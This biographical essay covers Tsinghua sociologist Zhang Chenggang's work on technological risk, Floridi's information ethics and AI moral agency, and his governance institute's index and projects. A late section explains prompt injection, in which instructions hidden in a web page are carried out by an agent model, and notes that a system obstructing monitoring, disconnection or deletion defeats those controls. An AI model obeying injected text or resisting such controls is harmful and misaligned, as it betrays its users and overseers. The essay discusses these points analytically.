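# Zhang Chenggang: career and writings on technology, risk and artificial intelligence

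## Education, first posts and work on technology and modernity, to 2017

Zhang Chenggang (张成岗, born 1973) is a professor of sociology at Tsinghua University in Beijing who writes about the risks and governance of new technology. He began in the philosophy of technology, which asks what technology is, how it shapes human life and how people should judge it, and in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. He has published articles on AI ethics since 2018 and directs Tsinghua's Institute for Social Governance and Development. He has exactly the same name as a biomedical scientist, and the labour economist 张成刚 has a name that is spelled the same way in Roman letters.

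### Philosophy of technology and STS in China

Philosophy of technology entered Chinese universities through the "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法), the branch of Marxist philosophy that deals with nature, science and engineering. Liu Baojie's history of the field, *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据* (2026), begins in June 1956, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy set up a research group on the dialectics of nature under Yu Guangyuan. The group's journal printed 515 papers over the next ten years. Liu identifies two papers on method from early 1957 as the first Chinese philosophy of technology, one by Qian Xuesen, the pioneer of engineering cybernetics, and one by the philosopher Chen Changshu. Qian wanted philosophers to study the guesswork and rules of thumb that engineers use to solve hard practical problems, and Chen thought that philosophers of technology should master at least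 one science or technology themselves. The field's early work stayed close to practical engineering. In 1960 a group in Harbin published an essay on the "contradictions" in machine tools built from standard blocks, and Mao Zedong wrote to ask for more.

The institutions came later. A first national conference met in Chengdu in November 1985 and founded a specialist group, and from 1993 Northeastern University ran a doctoral programme mainly in philosophy of technology. Liu dates the next stage from 2001 to 2015. China had joined the World Trade Organization, conflicts between technology, society and the environment were worsening, and Chinese philosophers were reading many foreign authors. About half the books in Northeastern's doctoral series introduced foreign thought. Most of Zhang's career before 2017 falls in these years. His early work, with its Western theorists, translations and worry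 about nature, looks very much like a product of that period.

In China, STS is both a field and a kind of university centre. These centres grew partly out of philosophy, and their members can lean towards philosophy or sociology. Tsinghua has examples besides Zhang. Tsinghua University's *Li Zhengfeng* describes a professor of sociology who has served as an executive member of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature and as chairman of the Chinese Sociological Association's committee on the sociology of science. According to Tsinghua University's *Hong Wei*, Hong is an associate professor of sociology and associate director of the university's STS centre. Moving from the philosophy of technology to a professorship in sociology is a smaller change there than the names of the two disciplines suggest.

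### Education and posts

Only the outline of Zhang's early career is firmly established. According to the author's note in his 2007 article *技术风险的现代性反思*, he was born in Shijiazhuang, Hebei province, held a doctorate and was an associate professor at Tsinghua's STS centre. The evidence for where he took the doctorate is weaker. Asia Growth Partners' *Chenggang Zhang*, an entry in a commercial directory of experts, names Nanjing University but gives no year, department or thesis title. It also lists a Jiangsu provincial prize for an excellent dissertation in 2001. The prize is consistent with a doctorate from Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu, but the directory does not link the two.

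He has taught at Tsinghua since 2002, according to Tsinghua University's *Zhang Chenggang*, and he was signing articles from the STS centre by December 2003. The directory also lists three undated visiting posts: two in Paris, at Sciences Po and the Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme (a human sciences research foundation), and a visiting professorship at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Tsinghua's profile doesn't mention these posts, but it is only a few lines long.

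At some point after 2007 Zhang became a professor in the sociology department. Neither Tsinghua's profile nor the department's staff list dates the change or gives a reason for it. The staff list, Tsinghua University's *师资力量*, gives his current fields as the sociology of technology, social governance and policy, risk and disaster research, science and technology strategy, and the ethics of emerging technology. Philosophy is no longer among them, although most of these topics have roots in what he wrote as a philosopher.

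### The problem of modern technology

The directory lists two books by Zhang on technology in general, "Modern Technology Issues Research" and "Technology and Modernity Research" (in Chinese these would be 现代技术问题研究 and 技术与现代性研究), without publishers or dates. The first shares its key phrase with a 2003 article by Zhang, *现代技术问题*, which is a fair guide to what he meant by the phrase.

He asks there how technology moved "from the edge to the centre" of modern thought. On his account, nobody needed to treat technology as a problem for a long time, because steady progress since the industrial revolution kept confirming the Enlightenment's optimism and the myth that humans command nature. In the twentieth century the results of technology diverged further and further from its aims, disturbing individual lives, society and the environment, and thinkers who shared little else took up the subject.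 Zhang writes that phenomenology, existentialism, the Frankfurt School of critical theory, the green movement, futures studies and postmodern thought can all be placed on an axis formed by the technology problem. He quotes with approval the remark that technology may not be the source of today's problems but reflects all of them.

That thesis is more historical than philosophical, since it explains why so many people came to worry about technology but leaves open whether they were right. It also treats the problem as mainly Western, a result of how the rich countries modernised. This raises an awkward question for China, which was then industrialising faster than any of them had.

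Zhang drew some of his concepts from books that, according to the directory, he translated. The most important is probably *Postmodern Ethics* by the Polish-British sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. Guo Taihui's *鮑曼思想研究* (2006) presents Bauman, Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck as the three most influential European theorists of modernity. In *Postmodern Ethics*, Bauman argues that modern societies tried to replace personal moral responsibility with codes and procedures, and that technology makes this worse by dividing every task into pieces so small that nobody is responsible for the whole. He also describes technology as a closed circle in which the cure for its damage is always more technology. Zhang's 2007 article lists the book twice in its references and makes this circle one of the main steps in its argument.

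The other three translations vary more in their relevance to the argument. In *Technology, Time, and the Conversations of Modernity*, Lorenzo Simpson treats technology as an attempt to master time by making the future predictable, and asks what happens to meaning when the attempt succeeds. The physicist John Ziman described in *Real Science* how research changed once it depended on large teams, outside money and practical goals, a standard topic in STS. Ronald Giere's *Understanding Scientific Reasoning* is a textbook on how to judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim. It has little to do with modernity, but Zhang's training covered the philosophy of science as well as the critique of technology.

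### The 2007 article on technological risk

Zhang uses "technological risk" to mean possible harm from technical systems themselves, including systems that work as their designers intended. His argument in *A Reflection on the Paradox of Technological Risk* (2007) has four steps.

It opens by defining a risk as a disaster that has not happened yet. From this, Zhang concludes that risk is a normal part of a technical system: "The technology risk is not abnormal."

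Zhang argues that risk is inevitable because the parts of modern technical systems are closely coupled and interact in complex ways. Close coupling means that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had made this argument famous in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread the plant's condition because of a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light. Zhang does not cite Perrow but does cite an engineering ethics textbook by Harris, Pritchard and Rabins that includes the argument.

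The third step is about repair. People naturally respond to a dangerous technology by adding another, such as a sensor, a backup or a piece of software. Zhang thinks this response is circular, and he blames dualistic thinking, which treats humans as controllers and nature as the thing they control. The Boeing 737 MAX is a later example. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software to correct for the change. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and its errors led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

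Finally, Zhang argues that modernity developed together with the human effort to control and possess nature, and that today's technological risk ironically reverses that effort, so that nature controls and possesses humans. He concludes that the way out of a society of technological risk is a harmonious relation between humans and nature, mediated by technical systems. The works he cites here include the historian Carolyn Merchant's *The Death of Nature* and William Leiss's study of the idea of dominating nature.

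If each run of a system carries an independent probability *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For any *p* above zero, this approaches certainty as *n* grows. If that is all "inevitable" means, Zhang is right, but the point is nearly trivial. The size of *p* still matters a great deal. Over a million runs, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent if *p* is one in a million, but about 1 per cent if *p* is one in a hundred million. Coupling and complexity may keep *p* above zero, but they do not settle how large it is.

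Some organisations seem to have pushed *p* very low. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley around Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of them complex and closely coupled, and found remarkably few serious accidents. The group credited spare capacity, constant training and a culture in which a junior sailor can halt flight operations. Perrow's side replies that a clean record may be luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a long series of near misses in the American nuclear forces, whose record had looked excellent. Zhang's second step is too quick, because this continuing dispute is about how organisations behave, and a premise about the structure of technical systems cannot settle it.

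The circle has a similar gap. Technical repair is futile only if each repair adds at least as much risk as it removes. Some do, as at Boeing, but over the longer run thousands of technical repairs made commercial flying far safer.

The remedy is harder to test because in the article's abstract Zhang names no rule, institution or design principle that would follow from a better view of nature. Flood control is one possible example, though not Zhang's own. A government that sees a river as something to subdue will raise the dikes after every flood, and people will build behind them. A government that grants the river some room may move the dikes back and let certain fields flood, as the Dutch did in the 2000s. The view of nature can therefore matter, but moving a dike is also engineering, since somebody has to calculate where the water will go. A different idea of nature helps people choose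 among technologies but does not remove their need for technology, as Zhang partly concedes by writing of harmony *through* technical systems.

Other writers faced the same difficulty. In *论技术理性与现代技术风险*, Ou Tinggao and He Faqin (2016) also criticise the use of risky technology to control technological risk, and also look to harmony with nature. More usefully, they add that this layering defeats the established systems of risk assessment. Zhang Qingxiong (2021), a philosopher at Fudan University, explains in *反思现代风险社会中的危与机* that Beck, who introduced the phrase "risk society" in 1986, instead traced the trouble to a mismatch between the logics by which wealth and risk grow. That diagnosis suggests institutional remedies, and Zhang Qingxiong draws from it a call for international cooperation and lasting global mechanisms. Zhang Chenggang's 2007 diagnosis suggests a change of outlook instead,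 which governments cannot enact.

### Technology and modernity

Zhang's second book is about how technology and modernity are related. Modernity here means the form of society that came with industry, science and the modern state, together with the ways of thinking that go with it. According to the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, nobody had settled this question. He argues that theorists of modernity wrote about rationalisation, the spread of calculation and control through social life, but mostly ignored actual machines. His main example is Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of modern society deals at length with markets and administrations but in its mature form leaves technology out. Scholars of technology, in contrast, showed through case studies how many interests go into a design, but lost sight of the larger society in which some people use technology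 to control others from above.

The older answer was technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg writes that determinism spread widely through the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War. Optimists praised technology for modernising everyone, while pessimists blamed it for the crisis of culture. Scholars have since largely abandoned determinism, partly because technical problems usually have more than one workable solution, so efficiency alone cannot determine which one is adopted. Feenberg compares technical development to a branching tree, whereas determinists pictured an arrow on its way to a target.

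Zhang's position is mutual construction, the view that technology and modern society make each other, so neither alone determines the outcome. For example, a household wants a large refrigerator only if it has a car, a supermarket within driving distance and nobody at home with time to shop every morning. Where those conditions hold, manufacturers build bigger refrigerators with bigger freezers, supermarkets stock more frozen food and small markets close, which makes the large refrigerator a necessity. In a dense city with a vegetable market downstairs, refrigerators can stay small and change much less. A determinist would say that refrigerators replaced the daily trip to the market with a weekly shop, but that explanation leaves out the social conditions that made large refrigerators useful.

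As it stands, the idea of mutual shaping is too general to be wrong, since almost any two things that coexist for long will affect each other. It becomes useful when it specifies who does the shaping, at what stage and how much. In *技术与组织关系的三个视角*, the sociologists Zhang Yan and Qiu Zeqi try to do this for organisations. Determinists since the 1950s had matched each type of technology to one type of organisation. A later school, drawing on Giddens, allowed one technology to produce many structures but could not explain which structure would appear where. Zhang Yan and Qiu look for the explanation in the dealings between the people behind the technology and the people in the organisation, since outsiders typically build a firm's information system to order. Their claim could be checked in a particular firm, whereas Zhang Chenggang's version is much harder to check because it concerns whole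 societies and eras.

Mutual construction is also in tension with Zhang's 2007 article. If society helps shape technology, then close coupling is partly a choice. A manufacturer that keeps no spare parts in stock has coupled its factory tightly to its suppliers, and it can loosen the coupling by paying for a warehouse. Technological risk is then inevitable only in the kind of systems that modern societies have so far preferred to build. This is a weaker claim than Zhang made in 2007, but it gives sociologists more to study, including how people decide which systems to build.

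## Writing on artificial intelligence since 2018

In May 2018 Zhang published two articles that extended his questions about risk and modernity to artificial intelligence. He wrote one with Zhang Zhengqing, also at Tsinghua, on what AI ethics can learn from the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. The other, in 南京社会科学 (Nanjing Journal of Social Sciences), covers AI's development, its risks and the rebuilding of order. In a 2019 article on technology, society and the remaking of modernity, he called for public discussion as a check on technical reasoning.

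China was by then investing heavily in AI. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, counted 107 Chinese AI projects that raised about 20 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2017, almost 50% more than in all of 2016. In July 2017 the government issued a national plan to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030. The plan also set deadlines for ethical norms, with the first norms for some fields due by 2020. Zhang and Zhang (2018), in *The Fourth Revolution*, start from the urgent need to build such norms. The plan is likely part of the article's context because the timing fits, but the abstract does not mention it, so it is not known whether the plan prompted the article.

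Floridi's ethics, which puts people and machines in the same category from the start, connects with Zhang's earlier work. In 2007 Zhang had blamed technological risk partly on dualistic thinking about humans and nature, but he had offered little to replace it.

### Floridi's fourth revolution

Sigmund Freud listed three blows to human vanity. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud's own psychoanalysis showed that people do not fully know their own minds. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier* (2008), Floridi adds a fourth, which he associates with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. In his account, humans are "informational organisms", or inforgs, which share an environment made of information, the infosphere, with engineered artefacts not so different from them.

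Information ethics, the moral theory that goes with this picture, treats people, machines and other things as informational entities with some moral standing, and counts damage to them as a harm. Environmental ethics had already extended moral concern from humans to other living things, and Floridi extends it to everything that exists. An obvious objection is that even deleting a spam message would then be a matter for moral regret. Floridi answers that most things have minimal standing, which other considerations easily override. This answer saves the theory from absurdity, but it also means that those other considerations decide nearly every case in practice.

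The "revolution" is also less of a discovery than the first two on the list. The Earth moves whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas describing a person as information is a choice, useful for some purposes, much as an airline describes a passenger as a weight. It doesn't show that people and software matter in the same way.

Philosophers have disagreed about what would be left of ethics afterwards. Byron (2010), in *Floridi's fourth revolution and the demise of ethics*, argues that a revolution on Floridi's terms would open human nature to engineering and end traditional ethical theory. In their subtitle, Zhang and Zhang raise a similar question about whether modernity ends or people reconstruct it. They favour reconstruction, since they want AI ethics to suit what they call a new society of "information modernity". Zhang Chenggang had spent years on the relation between technology and modernity,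 and this answer lets him continue that work with AI as the technology.

### Informational existence and technological identity

Zhang and Zhang adopt Floridi's account of how people now live, which they call "informational existence". It replaces "technological existence", in which people stand apart from their tools and use them to get things done. They connect the change with an excess of data and with automated information technology, which they think has overturned people's way of life. For example, borrowers do not use their credit records as tools and may never see them, but those records can determine whether they get a mortgage.

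They also discuss technological identity, which they say explains how cyberspace is becoming real while physical space is becoming virtual. Floridi calls this mixture "onlife". Hay Festival's *The Fourth Revolution*, an announcement of a talk by Floridi, gives the example of social media personas that feed back into people's real lives.

China later produced a harsher example. In 2020 its cities introduced health codes, which appeared on residents' phones and turned red when the system classed the owner as an infection risk. The system recorded people's movements, such as a walk through a station, and a red code could stop them from entering a building. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes, for reasons unrelated to infection, to 1,317 people with savings in troubled rural banks, some of whom had come to the city to demand their money. These people's bodies and bank claims had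 not changed, but their technological identity had, and they could not move freely. The city punished five officials.

### Third-order technology

Floridi classifies technologies by what they stand between. An axe is a first-order technology because it stands between a person and a piece of wood. A screwdriver is second-order because it stands between a person and a screw, which is itself a technology. A third-order technology has machines on both sides. An internet router, for instance, passes data from one computer to another, and no person needs to take part while it runs.

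Floridi calls the side of a tool that meets the user the interface, and the side that meets the thing it works on the protocol. A screwdriver's interface is its handle and its protocol is its tip, and anyone can see whether the tip fits the screw. Both sides of a router face other machines, so engineers have to fix in advance what each signal will mean, and someone has to build a means for people to watch or interrupt the process if they are to do so. Zhang and Zhang therefore locate the new problem of autonomy in third-order systems, and write that the problems of interface and protocol are more prominent there.

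In 2012, failures of protocol and interface cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The protocol failed because engineers reused an old software signal for a new purpose but installed the new program on only seven of eight servers. The eighth read the signal in its old sense and began sending unintended orders. The interface failed too. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these as alarms and nobody acted on them.

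Close coupling, the basis of Zhang's 2007 argument, is present at every step of this process. But third-order technology also complicates the remedy he proposed then, a harmony between humans and nature in which technical systems mediate between the two. Such mediation is reassuring when there is a person at one end, but with third-order technology there may be no person at either end.

Floridi's view of AI also bears on the mutual construction of technology and society. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Fourth Information Revolution and its Ethical and Policy Implications* (2015), he holds that AI "inscribes" the world, whereas other sciences describe it, because society builds an environment in which AI can run smoothly. Amazon's early warehouse robots could not find their way around an ordinary building, so the company put coded stickers on the floor and fenced people out.

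### Moral agency and blame

Zhang and Zhang draw two conclusions. The norms for AI should follow a new principle of moral agency, and practice should put responsibility first.

Most philosophers have reserved moral agency for beings with minds. Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders dropped that requirement in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They count anything that can do good or harm as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which details the observer looks at. Someone who sees only a program's behaviour may see it learn, while its programmer sees a fixed procedure.

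The main objection is that if the machine is a moral agent, its makers can blame it and avoid responsibility themselves. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued in 2008 that it is dangerous to think of computer systems as autonomous moral agents, since people design and deploy them. When a customer took Air Canada to a Canadian tribunal over wrong advice from its chatbot, the airline tried to blame the machine, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

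Floridi and Sanders had already answered this by separating accountability from responsibility. In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action, and responsible only if it also has the intentions and understanding that make praise or blame appropriate. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, although nobody thinks it weighed up its duties. Knight's eighth server was the source of a great deal of harm, but fining it would have made no sense, and the regulator fined the firm 12 million dollars.

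This reply answers the claim that machine agency *logically* excuses people. It is weaker against the claim that companies will use machine agency as an excuse, because lawyers such as Air Canada's would not observe a distinction made in a philosophy journal. Floridi and Sanders also see an advantage in sometimes being able to stop looking for a human culprit, which is what the critics fear.

Others have given better answers than the bare distinction. In 2008 Frances Grodzinsky, Miller and Marty Wolf concluded that a designer keeps strong moral responsibility even for a system that can rewrite all its own rules. In 2016 Floridi proposed that everyone in the network that produced a harm should bear full responsibility by default, until they can show that they had no part in it. His proposal is hard on people who had little control, but it gives everyone a reason to take care beforehand. It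 also seems the most natural reading of "responsibility first", although Zhang and Zhang's abstract does not specify whose responsibility they mean. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) still counts accountability among the problems that grow worse or change form as AI systems become more autonomous.

Zhang and Zhang's term for a moral agent, 道德主体, makes the distinction easier to miss because it also means "moral subject", which suggests an inner life that Floridi did not require. In *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Luo and Li more cautiously describe AI as having risen from a tool to a "quasi-subject". They place the practical responsibility on design, responses throughout a system's life and joint governance by several parties. This approach is safer because it gives people specific things to do whether or not they accept the idea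 of a quasi-subject.

### Rebuilding order and public discussion

Zhang's Nanjing article (2018, issue 5, pages 42–52) brings together the development of AI, the risks it poses and the rebuilding of order, a term from sociology. In 2007 his remedy had been a better relationship with nature, but here he argues that society needs repair.

Other Chinese authors have spelled out what such a repair might include. In *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021) propose a system of education reform, ethical norms, technical support, legal regulation and international cooperation. A ministry, university or company could start on nearly all of these measures right away, but they say less about who should decide what the rules are for.

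Zhang took up that question in 2019, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas distinguishes technical reasoning, which people use to find the best means to a given end, from communicative rationality, which they use to settle the ends themselves by giving reasons that others may challenge. Anyone can ask whether a statement is true, a proposal is right or a speaker is sincere, and an agreement counts only if nobody reached it under pressure. Habermas had warned since the 1960s that modern governments pass off questions about ends as technical ones and hand them to experts. Zhang wants public discussion to constrain technical reasoning.

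In the same year, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software ranked the Black patients as healthier. Its cost predictions were accurate enough, but using cost to measure illness was a mistake, of a sort that a wider discussion might have caught.

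Public discussion might also have missed the choice of target variable, since few people would think to ask about it. Habermas is not much help here because, as Feenberg complained, his mature theory largely leaves technology out. A debate about the aims of health care can go very well while engineers separately settle the matter in a line of code. To be a real check, discussion has to cover the design and happen early enough to affect it. Since 1987 Denmark has run conferences at which a small panel of citizens questions experts on a new technology and then writes its own report, which is at least a workable format.

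Freedom from pressure is a hard condition to meet anywhere, and harder in China, where the state restricts criticism of itself. People there do argue publicly about AI, sometimes in court. In 2019 Guo Bing, a legal scholar, sued a Hangzhou safari park that had started requiring annual pass holders to have their faces scanned. The courts ordered the park to delete the data. However, Guo's case was against a company rather than the state, and he won only after the system was running.

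### Generative AI and extreme risk

All of this predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Zhang spoke about digital governance at a forum in December 2025, but there is too little evidence to say whether generative AI changed his views.

Later developments have supported Zhang and Zhang's emphasis on interfaces and protocols. A language model that works as an agent reads web pages, calls other programs and sometimes instructs other models, which makes it third-order technology in Floridi's sense. Older software usually keeps commands and data in separate formats, but a language model receives both as text. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page, and the model may carry it out as if its user had given it. Engineers call this prompt injection, and it is the kind of protocol problem that concerned Zhang and Zhang, who wrote before it had a name.

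Their abstract does not mention catastrophe, loss of control or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). An abstract is too short to show that Zhang dismisses such risks, and he may well discuss them elsewhere. Other Chinese scholars do discuss them. In *人工智能风险研究*, Wang Yanyu (2020) treats strong AI as a major future risk and doubts that present governance can contain it, because ethical constraints and corporate self-regulation may both fail. In July 2026 a team at Fudan University under Yang Qingfeng published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence.

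Information ethics, as Zhang and Zhang found it, is not well equipped for a loss of control. Floridi and Sanders wrote that people can monitor an artificial agent that causes harm, modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it without a backup. These measures are sensible against a faulty trading program, but they all assume that people can still find the system and that it will not obstruct them, and these assumptions fail in a loss of control.

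## The governance institute, advisory posts and digital policy work

Most of Zhang's institutional work concerns social governance (社会治理), the Chinese policy term for managing social affairs through the Party, government, firms, communities and citizens together. In 2019 the Party's Central Committee added "support from science and technology" to its official formula for social governance, which gave a sociologist of technology like Zhang an official reason to study government. According to Meng Qingguo, Guo Yuanyuan and Wu Jinpeng, public administration scholars at Tsinghua, the Party had never before given technology so high a place in the system (*数字社会治理的概念内涵、重点领域和创新方向*, 2023).

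### The two research bodies

Zhang directs two bodies at Tsinghua, one of which is the Center for Social Innovation and Risk Management in the School of Social Sciences. The university's profile of him mentions the centre but not its projects, its founding date or the year he became director.

The other, the Institute for Social Governance and Development, is better documented, mainly because of a forum it held on 27 December 2025. People's Daily Online (2025) covered the forum in *创新引领,慧治未来*, which Huanqiu reposted. The article doesn't date the institute's founding or Zhang's appointment either, but it names Xiang Botao, the executive deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee, as chair of the management committee that oversees the institute. The committee met during the forum to hear Zhang report on the year's work and his plans for 2026. It asked the institute to work more closely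 with ministries and local governments, make more use of digital technology, put more of its research into practice and improve its services as a "high-end think tank".

The institute is therefore meant to be useful to the government. Party oversight is normal at Chinese universities and does not mean that officials choose the findings, but a body with this brief is unlikely to attack national policy in public.

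Tsinghua also has an Institute for Intelligent Society Governance, which is easy to confuse with Zhang's. It dates from 2019 and is associated with Su Jun, a scholar of science policy. Su's institute, not Zhang's, is the Tsinghua body behind the call for social experiments with AI that grew into a national programme.

### Outside posts

Asia Growth Partners' directory lists four outside posts for Zhang. It gives no dates, and neither Tsinghua's profile nor the coverage of the forum confirms any of them.

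The directory lists him as chairman of the technical sociology committee of the Chinese Sociological Association, the national learned society for sociologists. Such committees mostly organise conferences and bring specialists together, so the post would give him influence in the discipline but little in government. The directory also lists him as vice chairman of the China Development Strategy Research Association, whose members study long-term national planning. The association's committee on science and technology strategy co-hosted the December forum, which shows a working link with Zhang's institute. This is some indirect support for the listing, but it does not prove that he holds the post.

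The third post is vice director of a committee on food and drug emergencies within the China Emergency Management Association, a society for people who study or manage disasters. Such a committee can advise on, say, a contaminated vaccine, but regulators decide whether to recall it. The last post is membership of a "UN Expert Group on Technology Progress and Sustainable Development". The UN convenes many expert groups, some for years and others for a single meeting, and the directory does not identify the UN body that set this one up.

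None of these posts would let Zhang make policy. Chinese scholars more often influence policy by sending internal reports to officials, who may write comments on them and pass them down. Governments rarely publish the reports or comments, so an outsider can't tell whether Zhang's advice has changed any decision. Neither the profile nor the directory lists an editorial post at a journal.

### The social governance index

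At the forum Zhang presented the 2025 edition of the institute's China social governance and development index, which scores all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China. The average score remained stable or rose slightly from 2018 to 2025, which the institute takes as a sign of steady progress in the country's capacity to govern. People's Daily Online reports that the regions' scores were "basically level" (基本持平), which could mean level with one another or with the year before.

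The article's only detail about the method is that the index uses "multi-level indicators". Fang Kuangnan, Wang Xiaoying and Zhang Jing (2024), economists at Xiamen University, give more detail about a comparable index of national governance in *国家治理能力现代化评价指标体系及进展监测*. Their index has six main headings (the economy, politics, culture, society, ecology and Party building), divided into 21 second-level and 53 third-level indicators. They set target values for 2035 from government documents, experts' forecasts and past trends, and put China at 63.65 in 2021, more than halfway to the goal.

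Indexes like these usually begin by putting unlike things, such as hospital beds and settled disputes, on a common scale. A standard formula is

*s* = 100 × (*x* − min) / (max − min),

where *x* is a region's value on one indicator, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the comparison. The region's total is then a weighted average of its *s* values.

If the researchers take the minimum and maximum from each year's regions, the index won't show a change that is proportionally the same in every region. Suppose an indicator measures how long officials take to answer complaints. If every region halves its time, the minimum and maximum halve too, and no region's score changes. The scores would also stay the same if every region became twice as slow. Fixed targets like the Xiamen team's avoid this problem. Without knowing which method Zhang's institute uses, nobody outside it can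 tell whether a nearly flat average means that little changed.

The choice of weights can also change which province ranks higher, even when nothing has changed in either one. If one province scores 90 for public services and 50 for settling disputes, and another scores 60 and 80, they tie at 70 with equal weights. The first leads by 74 to 68 if services count for 60 per cent, and the second leads by 72 to 66 if disputes do.

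Between 2018 and 2025, China went through the Wuhan outbreak, the Shanghai lockdown of 2022 and a long slump in the property market. An average that stayed nearly level through all this might reflect resilient local government, or an index built mostly from things that change slowly, such as the number of social workers or community centres. A reader would need the yearly scores for each indicator, especially the ones that fell, to tell which.

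A score also reflects its makers' idea of good government. Xi Tianyang and colleagues (2023), at Peking University, criticize Western indexes on this ground in *国家治理指数和发展中国家现代化道路*, arguing that the leading ones serve Western strategic interests. They propose an index that judges developing countries by their actual results in development and governance. Their argument applies equally to Chinese indexes, because a think tank that serves national strategy also has reasons to count some things and leave out others. Publishing the indicators would let others check those choices.

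Even a well-made measure can cause problems once officials are judged by it. In *数智时代媒介化治理的路径探索*, Zhang Xuan (2026), a media scholar at Hubei University, reports that some places now assess grassroots government by its rate of online replies and by how actively people use its terminals. Community workers there spend more time keeping up the numbers and less time visiting people at home. There is no evidence that anyone uses the Tsinghua index to judge officials, but doing so would give provinces a reason to work on whatever it measures.

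### "Warm" and "responsible" government

At the forum, Zhang called for digital governance that is "warm" (有温度) and "responsible" (负责任). He described digital and intelligent governance as an important route to modernising social governance, and said that the digital society had grown from a technical supplement into a core support of Chinese modernisation. He also said that government is moving from reacting to problems to anticipating them, and from departments working separately to working together.

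Officials and academics in China often use "warm" to mean humane, and at least two other speakers used it that day. Xiang wanted digital governance to be warmer and closer to people's daily lives, with proper rules for algorithms and a narrower digital divide. Wang Yuming, a mechanical engineer, called for innovation with warmth. The aim is sound, but an official could not decide which system to buy or switch off from that word alone. "Responsible" is more promising because it raises the question of who is accountable for a mistake. People's Daily Online does not report how Zhang would answer that question.

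The question becomes pressing when government tries to predict problems. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 residents, 100 will need urgent help this month. A program correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, so fewer than two in a hundred of the 5,085 people it flags need help. The mistakes do little harm, and may even be welcome, if a flag sends a volunteer to check on someone who lives alone, but the same error rate is intolerable if it sends the police to question a possible troublemaker. A responsible system would at least let people learn that it had flagged them and challenge the result, and would require a named official to reply.

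Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, came closer to proposing practical tests. He described AI as an immature technology already in large-scale use, and said its risks, such as leaks of private data, need to be controlled while it runs. He wanted ordinary people to evaluate the projects and warned against vanity projects that officials build to advance their careers. The demand for warmth would have some practical effect if a city let residents' ratings decide whether it renewed a contract.

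### Counties and eldercare

The forum also released a study of governance in China's counties, which the institute conducted with the state-owned company China Telecom. County governments apply national policy in villages and small towns, often with few specialist staff, so they are worth studying. The institute presents the study as a summary of local experience that complements the broad picture in the index.

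China Telecom also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells networks, cloud computing and digital services to local governments, and Wang Zhihua, a deputy head of its division for government and business clients, spoke at the forum about how digitalisation could improve the work of counties. The company describes the partnership as a way to combine the strengths of government, business and universities and use AI in social governance. A supplier may well know better than a professor why a system fails in a poor county, but it gains nothing from a finding that the county should have hired more staff instead. People's Daily Online does not report how the researchers chose their counties, who paid for the study or what they found. The study's value depends heavily on whether it includes counties where digital systems failed.

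The eldercare project is part of the national experiments in intelligent social governance. *Open Forum 25 Explore the Road of Intelligent Social Governance in Advance* (2022), a session notice from the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), lists eldercare among the programme's fields, along with education, health, community governance and several others. By June 2025 the programme had 92 experimental bases, according to Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). Zhang's institute and the School of Social Sciences jointly submitted a project on smart care for older people at home and in their communities, set in one of the programme's comprehensive bases. The coverage of the forum does not identify the base, the technology or any other partner.

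The project won a first prize in the 2025 Jingrui science and technology awards, which honour work on housing and cities. Nie Meisheng chairs both the awards committee and the Jingrui foundation. At the same forum, the foundation launched another award, for smart governance. Nie and Zhang had proposed it together, and it relies on the institute's academic support. Because the prize-giver and the winner are partners, the prize isn't independent evidence that the project helps older people, though it may be deserved.

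Social experiments, the method that gives the programme its name, would provide better evidence. In *智能社会研究*, Su Jun's team recommends them because they can show cause and effect in real settings. A city could choose 40 similar neighbourhoods, draw lots to decide which 20 get fall sensors and an AI assistant, and compare the two groups a year later. Without the draw, the richest or best-run neighbourhoods tend to get the equipment first, and their results are wrongly attributed to it.

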